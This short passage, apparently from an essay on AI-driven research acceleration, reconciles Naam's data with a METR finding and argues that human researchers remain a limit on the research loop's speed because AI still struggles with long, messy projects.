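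Naam's data and METR's finding can both be right. A company can speed up its research a good deal by giving AI thousands of short tasks while people plan the work and combine the results. But to replace those people, AI has to manage the long, messy projects on which Naam finds the slowest progress. Until it can, human researchers remain one limit on the loop's speed.
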